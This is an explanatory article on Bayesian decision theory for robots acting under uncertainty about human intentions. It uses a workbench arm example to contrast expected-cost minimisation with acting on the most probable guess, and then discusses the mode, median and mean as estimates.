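# Choosing robot actions under uncertainty about human intentions: expected cost, 0-1 loss and the limits of the most probable guess

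## A robot, a person and an uncertain intention

Robots that work near people have to act without being certain what those people will do next. The right action for an arm on an assembly bench depends on whether a worker is about to reach across its path, and the right action for a car depends on whether the driver alongside means to change lanes. No sensor measures these intentions. Bayesian decision theory is a standard mathematical way to make such choices. It derives an action from a probability for each possible intention and a number for how bad each outcome would be.

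An intention here means what the person is about to do or wants done. In *Towards Intuitive Human-Robot Cooperation*, Schmid, Wörn and colleagues treat it as a state of mind that the robot can only estimate from outward clues. In their test case, a robot holds a pot in front of a person with a cup in one hand and a tray in the other. The robot should pour if the person presents the cup, and set the pot on the tray if the person moves the tray forward. Sometimes the person does neither clearly, and the robot still has to choose an action, even if only to wait.

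Any problem of this sort consists of the possible intentions, a probability for each, the actions the robot can take, and a cost function.

The list of intentions can be coarse, but it should cover every relevant possibility. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, recommends working with "modest little worlds, tailored to particular contexts". He makes a small world from a large one by ignoring distinctions between possibilities, not by dropping some of them. A robot's designer can therefore group all harmless hand movements under one heading, "stays clear", as long as every other movement also falls under some heading.

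The probabilities the robot starts with are called the prior. As it observes the person, it updates them, and the updated probabilities are called the posterior, or the robot's belief. The robot's actions need not correspond one-to-one with the person's intentions. The cost function, which statisticians call a loss function, assigns a number to each pair of action and true intention. Many roboticists reverse the sign and call it a reward. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017), for example, describes robots as looking for the actions with the highest expected reward.

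### The workbench example

A robot arm is about to cross a bench it shares with a person when the person reaches out. The person's hand will either stay clear of the arm's path or cross it. The arm can proceed at full speed, slow down, or stop and wait. The costs below are in seconds of lost work, with any other harm counted as the number of lost seconds the designer judges equally bad.

| Action | Person stays clear | Person crosses |
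|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 |
| Slow down | 3 | 20 |
| Stop | 8 | 8 |

The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Proceeding has no cost if the person stays clear and a high cost if the arm hits a hand. Slowing down wastes three seconds if the person stays clear, and greatly reduces the harm from a crossing but doesn't eliminate it. Stopping delays the task by eight seconds whatever the person does, because the arm has to halt and start again.

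Time is a natural unit of cost for work at a bench. Hoffman and Breazeal (2007), in *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, used it in a simulated factory where a person and a robot build carts at a shared workbench. The person brings the parts, the robot fetches the tool that joins them, and the cost of an action is its duration. Contact between an arm and a hand is harder to express in seconds, so somebody has to judge its cost, and the 100 in the table stands in for that judgement.

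### Estimating an intention and choosing an action

The posterior is enough to predict what the person will do, but deciding what the arm should do also requires the costs. Robot software often separates prediction from decision. In the architecture of Schmid and colleagues, one module combines sensor readings and stored knowledge into probabilities for the possible intentions and passes them to a planner, which picks the task.

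Hoffman and Breazeal's simulated robot shows how far the action with the lowest expected cost can differ from the one that follows the most probable guess. The robot learned its probabilities by counting which tool was needed next in each situation, and its costs came from the distances between the tools. In one run, it stood at the bench holding a rivet gun, and a simulated partner brought a wheel every time, so the next tool was always a wrench. The robot could wait, put the rivet gun back, or put it back and fetch the wrench on the same trip. After eight such trials, fetching the wrench had a lower expected cost than waiting. Even after 31, however, only putting the rivet gun back had a lower expected cost than also fetching the wrench. A wrong guess was very unlikely by then, but it would have required so much walking that the robot did better not to act on the prediction.

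The separation predates robotics and goes back to the mathematician Abraham Wald. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, his 1939 paper showed that the two main problems in statistics at the time, testing hypotheses and estimating quantities, were special cases of a single decision problem. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, illustrates the general theory with an inspector who examines a sample from a factory lot, which contains an unknown share of defective units, and then accepts or rejects the lot. Accepting causes no loss if the share of defectives is below some limit, and above that limit the loss grows with the excess. The loss from rejecting a good lot is larger the better the lot is. Wald treats this loss function as a "datum of the problem", because the inspector can't learn from the sample how much a bad lot matters. Similarly, the robot can't learn the cost table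 for the bench by watching the person's hand, however long it watches.

In most statistical problems studied before Wald's, each available decision amounted to accepting some hypothesis about the true state of things. Wald chose not to build this feature into his theory. He pointed out that a problem can include a decision that is not optimal for any state, and that it is then meaningless to read the decision as accepting a hypothesis. Slowing down on the bench is such a decision, because proceeding is better if the person is sure to stay clear and stopping is better if the person is sure to cross. A designer who first asks which intention is the true one, and then looks up the best action for it, will therefore never choose slowing down.

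Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011) recounts that Wald rejected the Bayesian philosophy of probability and used priors to prove theorems, not to make recommendations. He favoured the minimax rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. On the bench, with no observation, minimax would always stop the arm, because stopping has a worst-case cost of 8, compared with 100 and 20 for the other two actions. It would do so even if people crossed only once in a million reaches, which is a serious drawback of ignoring probabilities.

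In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage objected to views on which probability applies only to repeatable events such as coin tosses. He argued that anyone who holds such a view cannot say how probable a particular proposition is given the evidence, and so cannot work out which of several actions is the most promising. Savage took probability to measure a particular individual's confidence in a particular proposition. This definition suits the bench, because this reach by this person happens only once. He combined such probabilities with utilities, which are costs with the sign reversed, to get the rule of maximising subjective expected utility. According to Giocoli's history, Savage had meant to rebuild the traditional methods of statistics on this foundation and conceded that he had failed, but economists adopted the theory as their standard account of rational choice.

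### One Bayesian update

Suppose that people at this bench cross the arm's path in one reach out of four, so the prior probability of crossing is 0.25 and that of staying clear is 0.75. The camera then detects the start of the hand's motion. Suppose that a motion like this one has probability 0.2 when the person is going to cross and 0.6 when the person is going to stay clear. These two likelihoods need not add up to 1, since each is the probability of the same motion under a different intention.

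Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and then rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

- Crossing: 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05
- Staying clear: 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45
- Sum: 0.50

The posterior probability of crossing is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10, and that of staying clear is 0.90.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds that the person will stay clear are 3 to 1, and the observed motion is three times as likely if they do, so the odds become 9 to 1. Only the ratio of the likelihoods affects the posterior, so likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.06 would have given the same result.

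A robot can repeat the step with every new frame, using the last posterior as the next prior. A second piece of evidence, as strong as the first and independent of it given the intention, would lower the probability of crossing to about 0.04. If it favoured crossing equally strongly instead, the probability would return to 0.25. People also change their minds mid-reach. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, therefore follows each Bayesian update with a second step that shifts some probability between intentions, according to how likely a person is to switch. Schmid and colleagues link successive intentions in their model for the same reason.

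### Where the likelihoods come from

The prior can come from counting past reaches or from treating all the intentions as equally probable at the start. The likelihoods are harder to obtain because they require a model that runs from intention to action. Schmid and colleagues call this a forward model because intentions cause actions, not the reverse. With enough recordings of people at the bench, an engineer could estimate this model by counting. The common alternative is to start from an assumption about how people pursue their goals.

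That assumption is the "noisily rational" or Boltzmann model, which roboticists took over from cognitive science. People tend to do what serves their goal, but not without fail, and they are exponentially likelier to take an action the better it serves the goal. If C(a, i) is what action a costs a person who has intention i, then

P(a | i) = exp(−β C(a, i)) / Σ exp(−β C(a′, i)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ that the person could take. The parameter β, the rationality coefficient, sets how closely people keep to the best action. As β approaches zero, all actions become equally likely, and watching the person reveals nothing. When β is very large, the person almost always takes the best action, so that one small detour is enough to all but rule an intention out.

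The C in this formula is the person's cost, in effort or time, and is unrelated to the table for the arm. Hu and colleagues likewise use one function for the human driver, to predict what the driver will do, and another for the robot car, to plan its route.

The likelihoods in the bench example fit the model if the hand can set off in three ways. Suppose that for a person who means to stay clear, the observed motion is the quickest and the other two each take 1.1 seconds longer. For a person who means to cross, one of the other two is the quickest, and the observed motion is one of those that take 1.1 seconds longer. With β at 1 per second, the quickest motion is e^1.1, or about three, times as likely as each of the others. The three probabilities are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the observed motion has probability 0.6 if the person means to stay clear and 0.2 if the person means to cross.

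The probability of crossing depends a good deal on β. After the same motion, it would be about 16% if β were 0.5 and about 4% if β were 2. Hu and colleagues' car holds a joint belief over the driver's intention and β, and updates both from what the driver does, which offers some protection when the model fits a particular person badly.

On a real floor, the costs come from a map. *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference* (Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2021) divides the space into cells and scores each possible next move by its own cost plus the cost of the lowest-cost route from there to the supposed goal. A step on a short route to the door but a long one to the window is therefore evidence that the door is the goal. In tests on simulated robots and recordings of people walking about a room, the method was fast enough to keep up with the motion.

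There is some evidence that inference of this kind makes a robot a better partner. Dragan reports an online study in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a simulated robot. One version of the robot revised its plan each time the person reached a target. Another used Bayesian inference to predict the next target and revised its plan before the person got there, and this version did better. But a wrong prediction in a puzzle wastes only a little time, so the study could not show what a robot should do when a wrong prediction means hitting somebody's hand.

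Schmid and colleagues consider the choice easy when one intention is clearly much more probable than the rest. The planner then carries out the task that goes with that intention. The bench seems to be such a case. "Clear" has a probability of 90%, and the matching action is to proceed, which costs 0 if the guess is right and 100 if it is wrong.

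## Finding the action with the lowest expected cost

Over many reaches like this one, proceeding would cost an average of 10 seconds. The other two actions have lower averages:

- Proceed: 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 100 = 10
- Slow down: 0.90 × 3 + 0.10 × 20 = 4.7
- Stop: 0.90 × 8 + 0.10 × 8 = 8

These averages are the expected costs. Slowing down has the lowest, so the arm should slow down, although the person will probably stay clear.

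The general rule has the same form. After an observation x, the expected cost of action a is

EC(a | x) = Σ P(i | x) L(a, i),

where the sum runs over the intentions i, P(i | x) is the posterior, and L(a, i) is the entry in the arm's cost table. The action with the smallest sum is the Bayes action.

The same rule applies outside robotics. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, gives the example of a brain scan, where the patient either has a tumour or doesn't, but the doctor can operate, send the patient home or order more tests. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stresses that the best action may be one that suits a less probable situation. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment even when the payment is most likely legitimate.

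### From one reach to many

A designer usually cares about the average cost over thousands of reaches. Choosing the Bayes action after each observation also minimises that average, and Ferrer gives the short proof. Call the robot's policy d, so that d(x) is the action it takes after observing x. Its average cost is

Σ P(x) [ Σ P(i | x) L(d(x), i) ],

where the outer sum runs over the observations and the inner one over the intentions. The action the robot takes after one observation affects only the bracket for that observation. Making every bracket as small as possible therefore makes the total as small as possible. The robot doesn't even need to know P(x), how often each observation occurs.

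The bench example illustrates this with numbers. The hand could start moving in three ways, and the same prior and likelihoods as before give a posterior for each.

| Motion | Share of reaches | Probability of crossing | Proceed | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest for staying clear | 50% | 0.10 | 10 | **4.7** | 8 |
| Quickest for crossing | 30% | 0.50 | 50 | 11.5 | **8** |
| Quickest for neither | 20% | 0.25 | 25 | **7.25** | 8 |

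The arm slows down after the first and third motions and stops after the second. This policy's average cost is 0.5 × 4.7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 7.25 = 6.2 seconds. Three actions and three motions give 27 policies, and none of the others has a lower average. For example, slowing down every time has an average cost of 7.25 seconds.

The proof assumes that the arm can choose afresh on each reach. If it could stop only ten times an hour, stopping now would use up a stop it might need later, and the brackets would no longer be independent. The guarantee also applies to the average cost under the robot's own probabilities, which may be wrong.

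### Decision thresholds

Since the posterior changes from reach to reach, it is useful to know at which probabilities the best action changes. If p is the probability of crossing, the expected costs are:

- Proceed: 100p
- Slow down: 3(1 − p) + 20p = 3 + 17p
- Stop: 8

Each of these is a straight line when plotted against p. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, a 2026 overview of statistical methods for comparing two versions of something, uses the same property to decide when to end an experiment. In its analysis, the expected cost of any fixed policy is linear in the posterior because it is a weighted average of the policy's costs under the two hypotheses.

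The best action changes where the two lowest lines cross. Proceeding and slowing down have the same expected cost when 100p = 3 + 17p, so p = 3/83, or about 0.036. Slowing down and stopping have the same expected cost when 3 + 17p = 8, so p = 5/17, or about 0.294.

| Probability of crossing | Bayes action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.036 | Proceed |
| 0.036 to 0.294 | Slow down |
| Above 0.294 | Stop |

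At a threshold, the two neighbouring actions have the same expected cost, so either can be chosen. Because the lines are straight, an action that is best at two values of p is also best at every value between them, so no action can be best over two separate ranges.

With three intentions, the posterior is a point in a triangle instead of on a line, and straight lines divide the triangle into regions. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) describes the general case, in which a cost table divides the set of all possible posteriors into decision regions.

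Doctors have used thresholds of this kind for decades. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two for a patient who may have a disease. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats at once if it is above the upper one, and orders a test if it is between them. The bench example has the same structure, except that its middle action, slowing down, helps by making a crossing less harmful rather than by providing information.

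### The threshold between two actions

A single formula gives the threshold between any bold action and any more cautious one. Let N be the extra cost of needless caution, which is what the cautious action costs over the bold one if the person stays clear. Let M be the extra cost of missing caution, which is what the bold action costs over the cautious one if the person crosses. Caution then wastes N with probability 1 − p and saves M with probability p. It has the lower expected cost when pM > (1 − p)N, which means when p exceeds

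p* = N / (N + M).

For proceeding and slowing down, N is 3 and M is 80, which gives 3/83 again. For slowing down and stopping, N is 5 and M is 12, which gives 5/17.

If the arm can't slow down and has to either proceed or stop, N is 8 and M is 92, so the threshold is 8/(8 + 92) = 0.08. At a 10% probability of crossing, this simpler arm should stop.

Textbook versions of the formula often assume that a correct decision costs nothing. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026), for example, has one cost for treating a healthy patient, another for failing to treat a sick one, and none for a correct decision. On the bench, stopping costs 8 seconds even when the person crosses, so it saves 92 seconds, not 100. A designer who put 100 into the formula would get a threshold of 0.074, which is slightly too low.

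The formula also applies directly to the evidence, as Ferrer shows. The simpler arm should stop if the motion's likelihood when the person means to cross, divided by its likelihood when the person means to stay clear, is greater than (8 × 0.75)/(92 × 0.25), or about 0.26. The observed motion has a ratio of 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33, so the arm should stop even though the motion is three times as likely from a person who means to stay clear.

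The threshold falls as the amount at risk grows. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the payment's value, while approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. Under the formula, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%. For a $1,000 payment, the threshold is under 4%.

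If the costs and probabilities are right, a designer can't improve on the threshold by adjusting it. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that any rule that departs from the threshold with positive probability, other than at an exact tie, has a strictly higher average cost.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) report in *The threshold model revisited* that few doctors use Pauker and Kassirer's model, because its thresholds seem implausibly far from those that doctors apply in practice. They suggest that some of the gap comes from misapplying the model. The formula requires the probability of the disease to be independent of the outcomes in the table, so doctors who define the disease by the event that the treatment prevents count that event twice.

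A robot's designer could make the same mistake by labelling the second column "the arm hits the hand" instead of "the person crosses". Slowing down makes a collision less likely, so that column's probability would depend on the action. If the designer also entered a lower cost for slowing down because it avoids most collisions, they would count the same benefit twice. The columns should describe what the person does, and the costs should cover the consequences.

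### Hedging actions

Slowing down is a hedging action. It is not the best action under either intention, but it is the Bayes action whenever the probability of crossing is between about 4% and 29%. A program that assumes one intention and picks the best action for it would never slow down, even with better sensors, because they would only improve its guess of the intention.

A compromise is not always worth having. Elkan notes that an action can be left out if some other action costs no more whatever the truth is. That rule doesn't exclude slowing down, but there is a stricter test. At p = 0.08, proceeding and stopping both have an expected cost of 8, so a useful compromise must have a lower expected cost than that. Slowing down has an expected cost of 4.36. It would still pass if the cost of a crossing at reduced speed rose from 20 to 65, but not to 70.

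If slowing down cost 70 when the person crosses, it would still cost less than stopping if the person stays clear, and less than proceeding if the person crosses. But an arm that proceeded at random 65% of the time and stopped otherwise would have an average cost of 2.8 if the person stays clear and 67.8 if the person crosses, compared with 3 and 70 for slowing down. Tewolde and Conitzer's *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets* cites Pearce's 1984 proof of the general result, that an action is best for some belief if and only if no random mixture of actions is strictly better in every case. The arm never has to choose at random, because a mixture's expected cost is an average of its actions' expected costs, so at least one of those actions has an expected cost that is no higher.

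Some actions that look like hedges are simply useful for several goals. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a kitchen robot that has narrowed its partner's goal to making a parfait or oatmeal. It fetches a spoon, which both dishes need, and identifies the dish when the person reaches for the sugar. If fetching the spoon is a good next step for either dish, a robot that assumed one of them could also have chosen it, though such a robot could not have chosen to slow down on the bench.

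### Changes to the costs that leave the choice unchanged

Multiplying every entry in a cost table by the same positive number, as when a designer converts seconds to minutes, never changes the Bayes action. Neither does adding the same amount to every action's cost under one intention. For example, if each crossing also delayed the worker by 50 seconds whatever the arm did, all three expected costs would rise by 50p and their order would stay the same.

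The second change can simplify a table. Subtracting 8 from every entry under "person crosses" gives 92 for proceeding, 12 for slowing down and 0 for stopping. At p = 0.10 the expected costs become 9.2, 3.9 and 7.2, each lower by 0.8. For the arm that can only proceed or stop, the only nonzero entries left are 8 and 92, and only their ratio affects the choice.

This also applies to a cost table that Elkan criticises, which comes with a well-known set of German credit data. In the table, the bank's cost is 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. Elkan calls this contradictory because refusing a customer has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the customer is. Measured in cash, a refusal costs 0 in both cases and a loan that the customer repays costs −1. Adding 1 to both entries for good customers turns the cash table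 into the criticised one, so under both tables the bank should lend if the probability of default is below 1/6. Elkan's objection does hold for adding up results, since the criticised table gives wrong totals when one group of customers contains more good payers than another.

Tewolde and Conitzer prove that, among methods that replace each entry with some function of that entry alone, only combinations of these two changes preserve the best choices in every possible table. Their theorem is about games, where the other players' moves take the place of the person's intention.

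A payoff table can sometimes be changed in other ways without affecting which action is best at each probability. One example, from earlier work by Liu, has three actions with payoffs of 6 and 0, 0 and 6, and 4 and 4 in two possible cases. The third action is a hedge, and is best when the probability of the first case is between 1/3 and 2/3. Changing the second action's payoffs to 2 and 5 changes neither threshold, even though no rescaling turns one table into the other.

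The best action depends on the size of the costs as well as their order. If a designer capped the cost of hitting a hand at 30, it would still be the highest cost in the bench table, but the expected cost of proceeding at p = 0.10 would fall from 10 to 3, and the arm would proceed.

Scaling only part of the cost can also change which action has the lowest expected cost. *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (2026) adds two cost terms, one for the time a task takes and one for coming too close to the person. Doubling both terms would not change the robot's choice, but doubling only the second would generally make the robot more cautious.

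### Excess cost

The excess cost of an action is its expected cost minus that of the Bayes action. At p = 0.10, the excess cost is 10 − 4.7 = 5.3 seconds for proceeding and 8 − 4.7 = 3.3 seconds for stopping. Adding the same amount to every cost in a column doesn't change these differences, but changing the units rescales them.

Compared with slowing down, proceeding saves 3 seconds in nine reaches out of ten and loses 80 in the tenth, for an average loss of 0.1 × 80 − 0.9 × 3 = 5.3 seconds per reach. Over a thousand reaches, that adds up to nearly an hour and a half. In hindsight, proceeding would have been the best choice in 900 of those reaches and stopping in the other 100. Slowing down would never have been the best choice, so a designer who judged actions this way would remove it, even though it has the lowest expected cost.

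Excess cost is small near a threshold. When p is between 0.036 and 0.294, the excess cost of proceeding is 83p − 3 seconds, which is about 0.3 seconds at p = 0.04 but almost 18 seconds at p = 0.25.

Suppose the arm always acts on the most probable intention, and stops when the two are equally probable. It proceeds after the first and third motions and stops after the second, so its average cost over the three motions is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 25 = 12.4 seconds, twice the Bayes policy's 6.2 seconds. Ferrer recommends dividing a system's average cost by that of the best policy that ignores the observations, and discarding any system that scores above 1. On the bench, the best such policy is to slow down every time, which costs 7.25 seconds. The arm that follows the most probable guess scores 1.7, so it does worse than it would by ignoring its camera and always slowing down.

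## When acting on the most probable intention is correct

Acting on the most probable guess does badly on the bench because of the bench's cost table, but the same rule is correct under some other costs. *Probable Points and Credible Intervals, Part 2* (Bååth, 2015) gives the example of someone defusing a bomb who has to cut a green, blue or red wire. Cutting the right wire has zero cost and cutting either wrong one sets off the bomb, so the best choice is the wire most likely to be right.

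These costs follow the 0-1 loss, which charges 0 for naming the true possibility and 1 for naming any other. A robot that names intention i pays nothing with probability P(i | x) and 1 otherwise, so

EC(i | x) = 1 − P(i | x).

The expected cost of an answer is the probability that it is wrong, so naming the most probable intention has the lowest expected cost. After the first motion on the bench, the expected cost is 0.10 for naming "clear" and 0.90 for naming "crosses". If its probabilities are right, a robot that always names the most probable intention therefore makes the fewest mistakes in the long run.

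For quantities with separate, countable values, the 0-1 loss is essentially the only loss function under which the most probable value is always the best answer. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) cites this result by Gneiting.

### What the rule assumes

The result carries over from naming an intention to choosing an action if each intention has its own right action and every wrong action exceeds the cost of the right one by the same amount. Suppose a robot fetches one of three tools, and the worker points to the right tool if the robot brings the wrong one. A mistake then wastes one trip. If all the trips take equally long, the robot should fetch the tool that the worker most probably wants.

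Now suppose a trip to get the drill takes 20 seconds, a trip to get the wrench or the hammer takes 5 seconds, and the probabilities that the worker wants the drill, wrench or hammer are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Fetching the drill first wastes 0.60 × 20 = 12 seconds on average, compared with 3.25 for the wrench and 3.75 for the hammer. The robot should fetch the wrench first, even though the worker is more likely to want the drill.

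The rule also assumes that no hedging action is available. Suppose we add to a 0-1 loss table an action that has a cost of 0.3 whatever the person intends. That action has a lower expected cost than acting on the most probable intention whenever that intention has a probability below 0.7. Asking the person instead of acting, at the same fixed cost, would have the same effect.

High stakes alone do not rule out acting on the most probable intention. Brand (2024), in *An Axiomatisation of Error Intolerant Estimation*, studies problems in which any error is intolerable and concludes that the most probable hypothesis is the best answer when the hypotheses are discrete. But his problem requires choosing a single hypothesis, and only the true one has zero loss. His conclusion therefore doesn't cover actions like slowing down, which a robot can take without choosing a hypothesis.

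### Safe cases with unequal costs

Acting on the most probable intention is also correct, even when some mistakes are worse than others, if one action is best for every plausible intention. If a worker is reaching for either the screws or the washers, and both lie well away from the arm's path, the arm should proceed in either case, so confusing the two does no harm. Whether an unlikely intention can be ignored depends on the costs, however. If there were also a 5% probability that the worker would cross the path, proceeding would have an expected cost of 5 seconds and slowing down would have one of 3.85 seconds, so the arm should slow down.

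Acting on the most probable intention is also safe when the posterior is concentrated enough to lie beyond every threshold. On the bench, the thresholds are crossing probabilities of 0.036 and 0.294. The more probable of two intentions always has a probability of at least 0.5, which is above both thresholds, so stopping is correct whenever "crosses" is the best guess.

The arm can act on the guess "clear" only when that guess is more than 96.39% probable. One motion is not enough evidence, but a second, independent motion like the first raises the probability to 96.43%, just above the threshold. Proceeding then has an expected cost of 3.57 seconds, compared with 3.61 for slowing down.

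### How the labels affect the best guess

The most probable intention depends on how finely the designer divides the possibilities. Suppose that "crosses" has a probability of 0.4, and that three harmless movements (reaching for the screws, reaching for the washers and drawing the hand back) have 0.2 each. "Crosses" is then the most probable intention, and a robot that acts on it stops. If the designer merges the three harmless movements into "clear", that becomes the most probable intention, at 0.6, and the robot proceeds, although neither the person nor the evidence has changed.

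The expected costs are the same under both sets of labels:

- Proceed: 0.4 × 100 = 40
- Slow down: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.8
- Stop: 8

The finer labels happen to produce the right action here, but they are not always safer. Suppose the person will cross with probability 0.6. If the designer splits crossing into three directions with probability 0.2 each, "clear" becomes the most probable label at 0.4, and the robot proceeds at an expected cost of 60.

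The 0-1 loss changes with the labels. It counts confusing a reach for the screws with a reach for the washers as an error when there are four labels, but not when there are two. Each answer is optimal for its own version of the loss, but neither version captures what matters when choosing the arm's action.

Merging intentions doesn't affect an expected-cost calculation if each action has the same cost under all of them. If drawing the hand back brought it close to the arm, the merged column would have to average different costs, weighted by the current probabilities. Those weights would change with each observation, so no fixed table would be right. A robot can safely follow Savage's advice to build small worlds by ignoring distinctions, as long as those distinctions don't affect the costs.

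### Mean, median and mode

Robots also have to predict quantities, such as where a hand will land or when it will arrive. The best single prediction again depends on the loss function.

Under squared loss, an error twice as large is four times as bad. The expected loss of a guess equals the variance plus the squared distance between the guess and the mean, so the mean is the best guess. Under absolute loss, the loss is proportional to the error. Moving the guess slightly to the right reduces the error if the truth lies to the right, and increases it otherwise. The best guess is therefore the median, which has half of the probability on each side.

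The 0-1 loss needs an adjustment for continuous quantities, because any exact value has probability zero. The usual version is 0 if the truth lies within a small window around the guess and 1 otherwise, so the best guess is the centre of the window that contains the most probability. A narrow window's probability is roughly its width times the density at its centre, so the best guess is usually close to the mode, where the density is highest.

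Bååth's main example shows how much these answers can differ. A search party is looking for a lost robot along a 120-mile strip of plains, mountains and forest. The robot is most likely in the forest, beyond the 75th mile, but it could also be on the plains, near the 15th or the 40th mile. The best place to start the search is in the forest under absolute loss, but in the mountains, where the robot is unlikely to be, under squared loss. The mode is at the 15th mile because the probability there, though smaller in total than in the forest, is concentrated in a narrow stretch.

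Of these, absolute loss fits the task best because the party splits into two groups that walk in opposite directions at a steady speed. Bååth then replaces the party with a satellite scan that finds any robot within 30 miles of its centre. This is a 0-1 loss with a wide window, and centring the scan on the 89th mile gives the highest chance of success, 60%.

The best centre for a wide window can also lie where the density is low. *Classification of small-ball modes and maximum a posteriori estimators* (Klebanov, Lambley and Sullivan, 2023) gives an example with two equally probable points. Similarly, suppose a worker is equally likely to drop a part at either of two spots 40 cm apart, and the robot holds a tray that extends 30 cm to each side of its centre. The tray always catches the part if it is centred midway between the spots, but only half the time if it is centred on one of them. A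 designer who uses a 0-1 loss should therefore set the window to the real tolerance of the task.

### Why the mode moves when the scale changes

Suppose the logarithm of a hand's arrival time, in seconds, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The mode of the logarithm is 0, which corresponds to 1 second, but the mode of the time itself is 0.78 seconds, according to a formula in *Mode of beta distribution is displaced?*, a forum discussion among statisticians.

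A density's peak can move when the scale changes because a density measures probability per unit of scale. Switching from the logarithm of a time to the time itself squeezes short times together and spreads long ones out, which raises the density at short times and lowers it at long ones. To keep the probability of every interval the same, the new density must include a correction factor, the Jacobian, which varies with how much the change of scale stretches each part. The two scales also correspond to different losses, because a narrow window allows a fixed error in milliseconds on the time scale and a fixed percentage error on the logarithmic scale.

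The median stays at 1 second, because half of the arrivals come earlier on either scale. The mean depends on the scale, since the mean time is 1.13 seconds but converting the mean logarithm back gives 1 second. *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) makes the same point about posterior means in general. Expected costs don't depend on the scale. If the arm incurs a cost only when the hand arrives within a second, that event has a probability of one half on either scale.

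Bob Carpenter's case study for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, gives another example. After four successes in ten trials, with all success rates equally probable beforehand, the posterior mode is a success rate of 0.40. If the program works with the log odds of success instead, the mode corresponds to a rate of 0.417. The posterior mean of the success rate is 0.417 in both cases, as long as the program includes the Jacobian. A robot that estimates how often people cross its path would get the same two modes after four crossings in ten reaches.

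The difference is small here but can be larger in other cases. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) warns that a model fitted by choosing its most probable parameters can make dramatically different predictions depending only on which parameterization its designer chose.

*Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) treats the mode's dependence on scale as a subtle issue that disappears once the analyst divides the scale into meaningful cells. For a robot, though, the cells are labels, and the best guess depends on where the designer draws their boundaries. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) instead redefines the density so that its peak is the same on every scale. Brand's related estimator for continuous problems divides the posterior density by a measure of how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring values. Both methods give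 a mode that doesn't change with the scale, but neither accounts for the cost of the robot's mistakes.

### When narrow windows don't lead to the mode

Bassett and Deride (2018) show in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* that the best guess under the 0-1 loss does not always approach the mode as the window shrinks, although many textbooks state that it does.

Their counterexample is a continuous density with a sharp peak of height 1 at zero and an endless row of flat-topped bumps to its right, starting near 1, 2, 3 and so on. The nth bump is about 1/2ⁿ wide and 1 − 1/2ⁿ high. The bumps get narrower and taller but never as tall as the peak, so the mode is zero.

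A window 1/4 wide, centred on the peak, contains a probability of about 0.167, because the density falls steeply on both sides. A window of the same width at the second bump contains at least 0.176, because that bump, though lower, fills the whole window. A window 1/16 wide contains the most probability at the fourth bump, and one 1/64 wide at the sixth. Along this sequence of shrinking windows, the best guess moves further from the mode.

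Bassett and Deride also give a condition that rules this out. For some height, the region where the density exceeds that height must be bounded and have some interior, meaning that it isn't just isolated points. Every sequence of best guesses then has a limit point, and every limit point is a mode. Densities with a single peak, including the normal distribution, satisfy the condition. So does any reasonably smooth density for where a hand will land on a bench, because the bench has a limited length.

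The textbook claim holds in a weaker sense even without the condition. If the density is finite, guesses that converge to the mode come arbitrarily close to the best possible score on a suitably rescaled version of the loss. In the counterexample, the mode scores almost as well as the distant bumps. The distance between them would still matter if the robot had to drive to the predicted point.

The condition only covers the limit, and a real task has a fixed window. No other fixed loss function gives the mode in every case either. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler prove this even for continuous densities with a single peak. They take two sequences of such densities that peak at different points but flatten towards the same uniform distribution. If a loss function always made the peak the best guess, the first point would have the lower expected loss throughout one sequence and the second point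 throughout the other, so their expected losses must be equal in the limit. Repeating the argument over every interval shows that the loss could not depend on the guess, which is a contradiction. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, had already ruled out indirect ways of finding such a loss for the mode in general.

*The MAP is not the territory* (Bardenet, 2025) describes two ways around these results. Marcelo Pereyra constructed a loss function under which the mode is the best guess for certain smooth, single-peaked posteriors. That loss depends on the posterior and therefore on the data, so on the bench the cost of an error would depend on what the camera had recorded. Gribonval and Nikolova showed that the posterior mean under some models equals the mode under a different model. An engineer who computes a mode may therefore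 get a sensible estimate, but under different assumptions from those in the formula.

### Why the mean is no general cure

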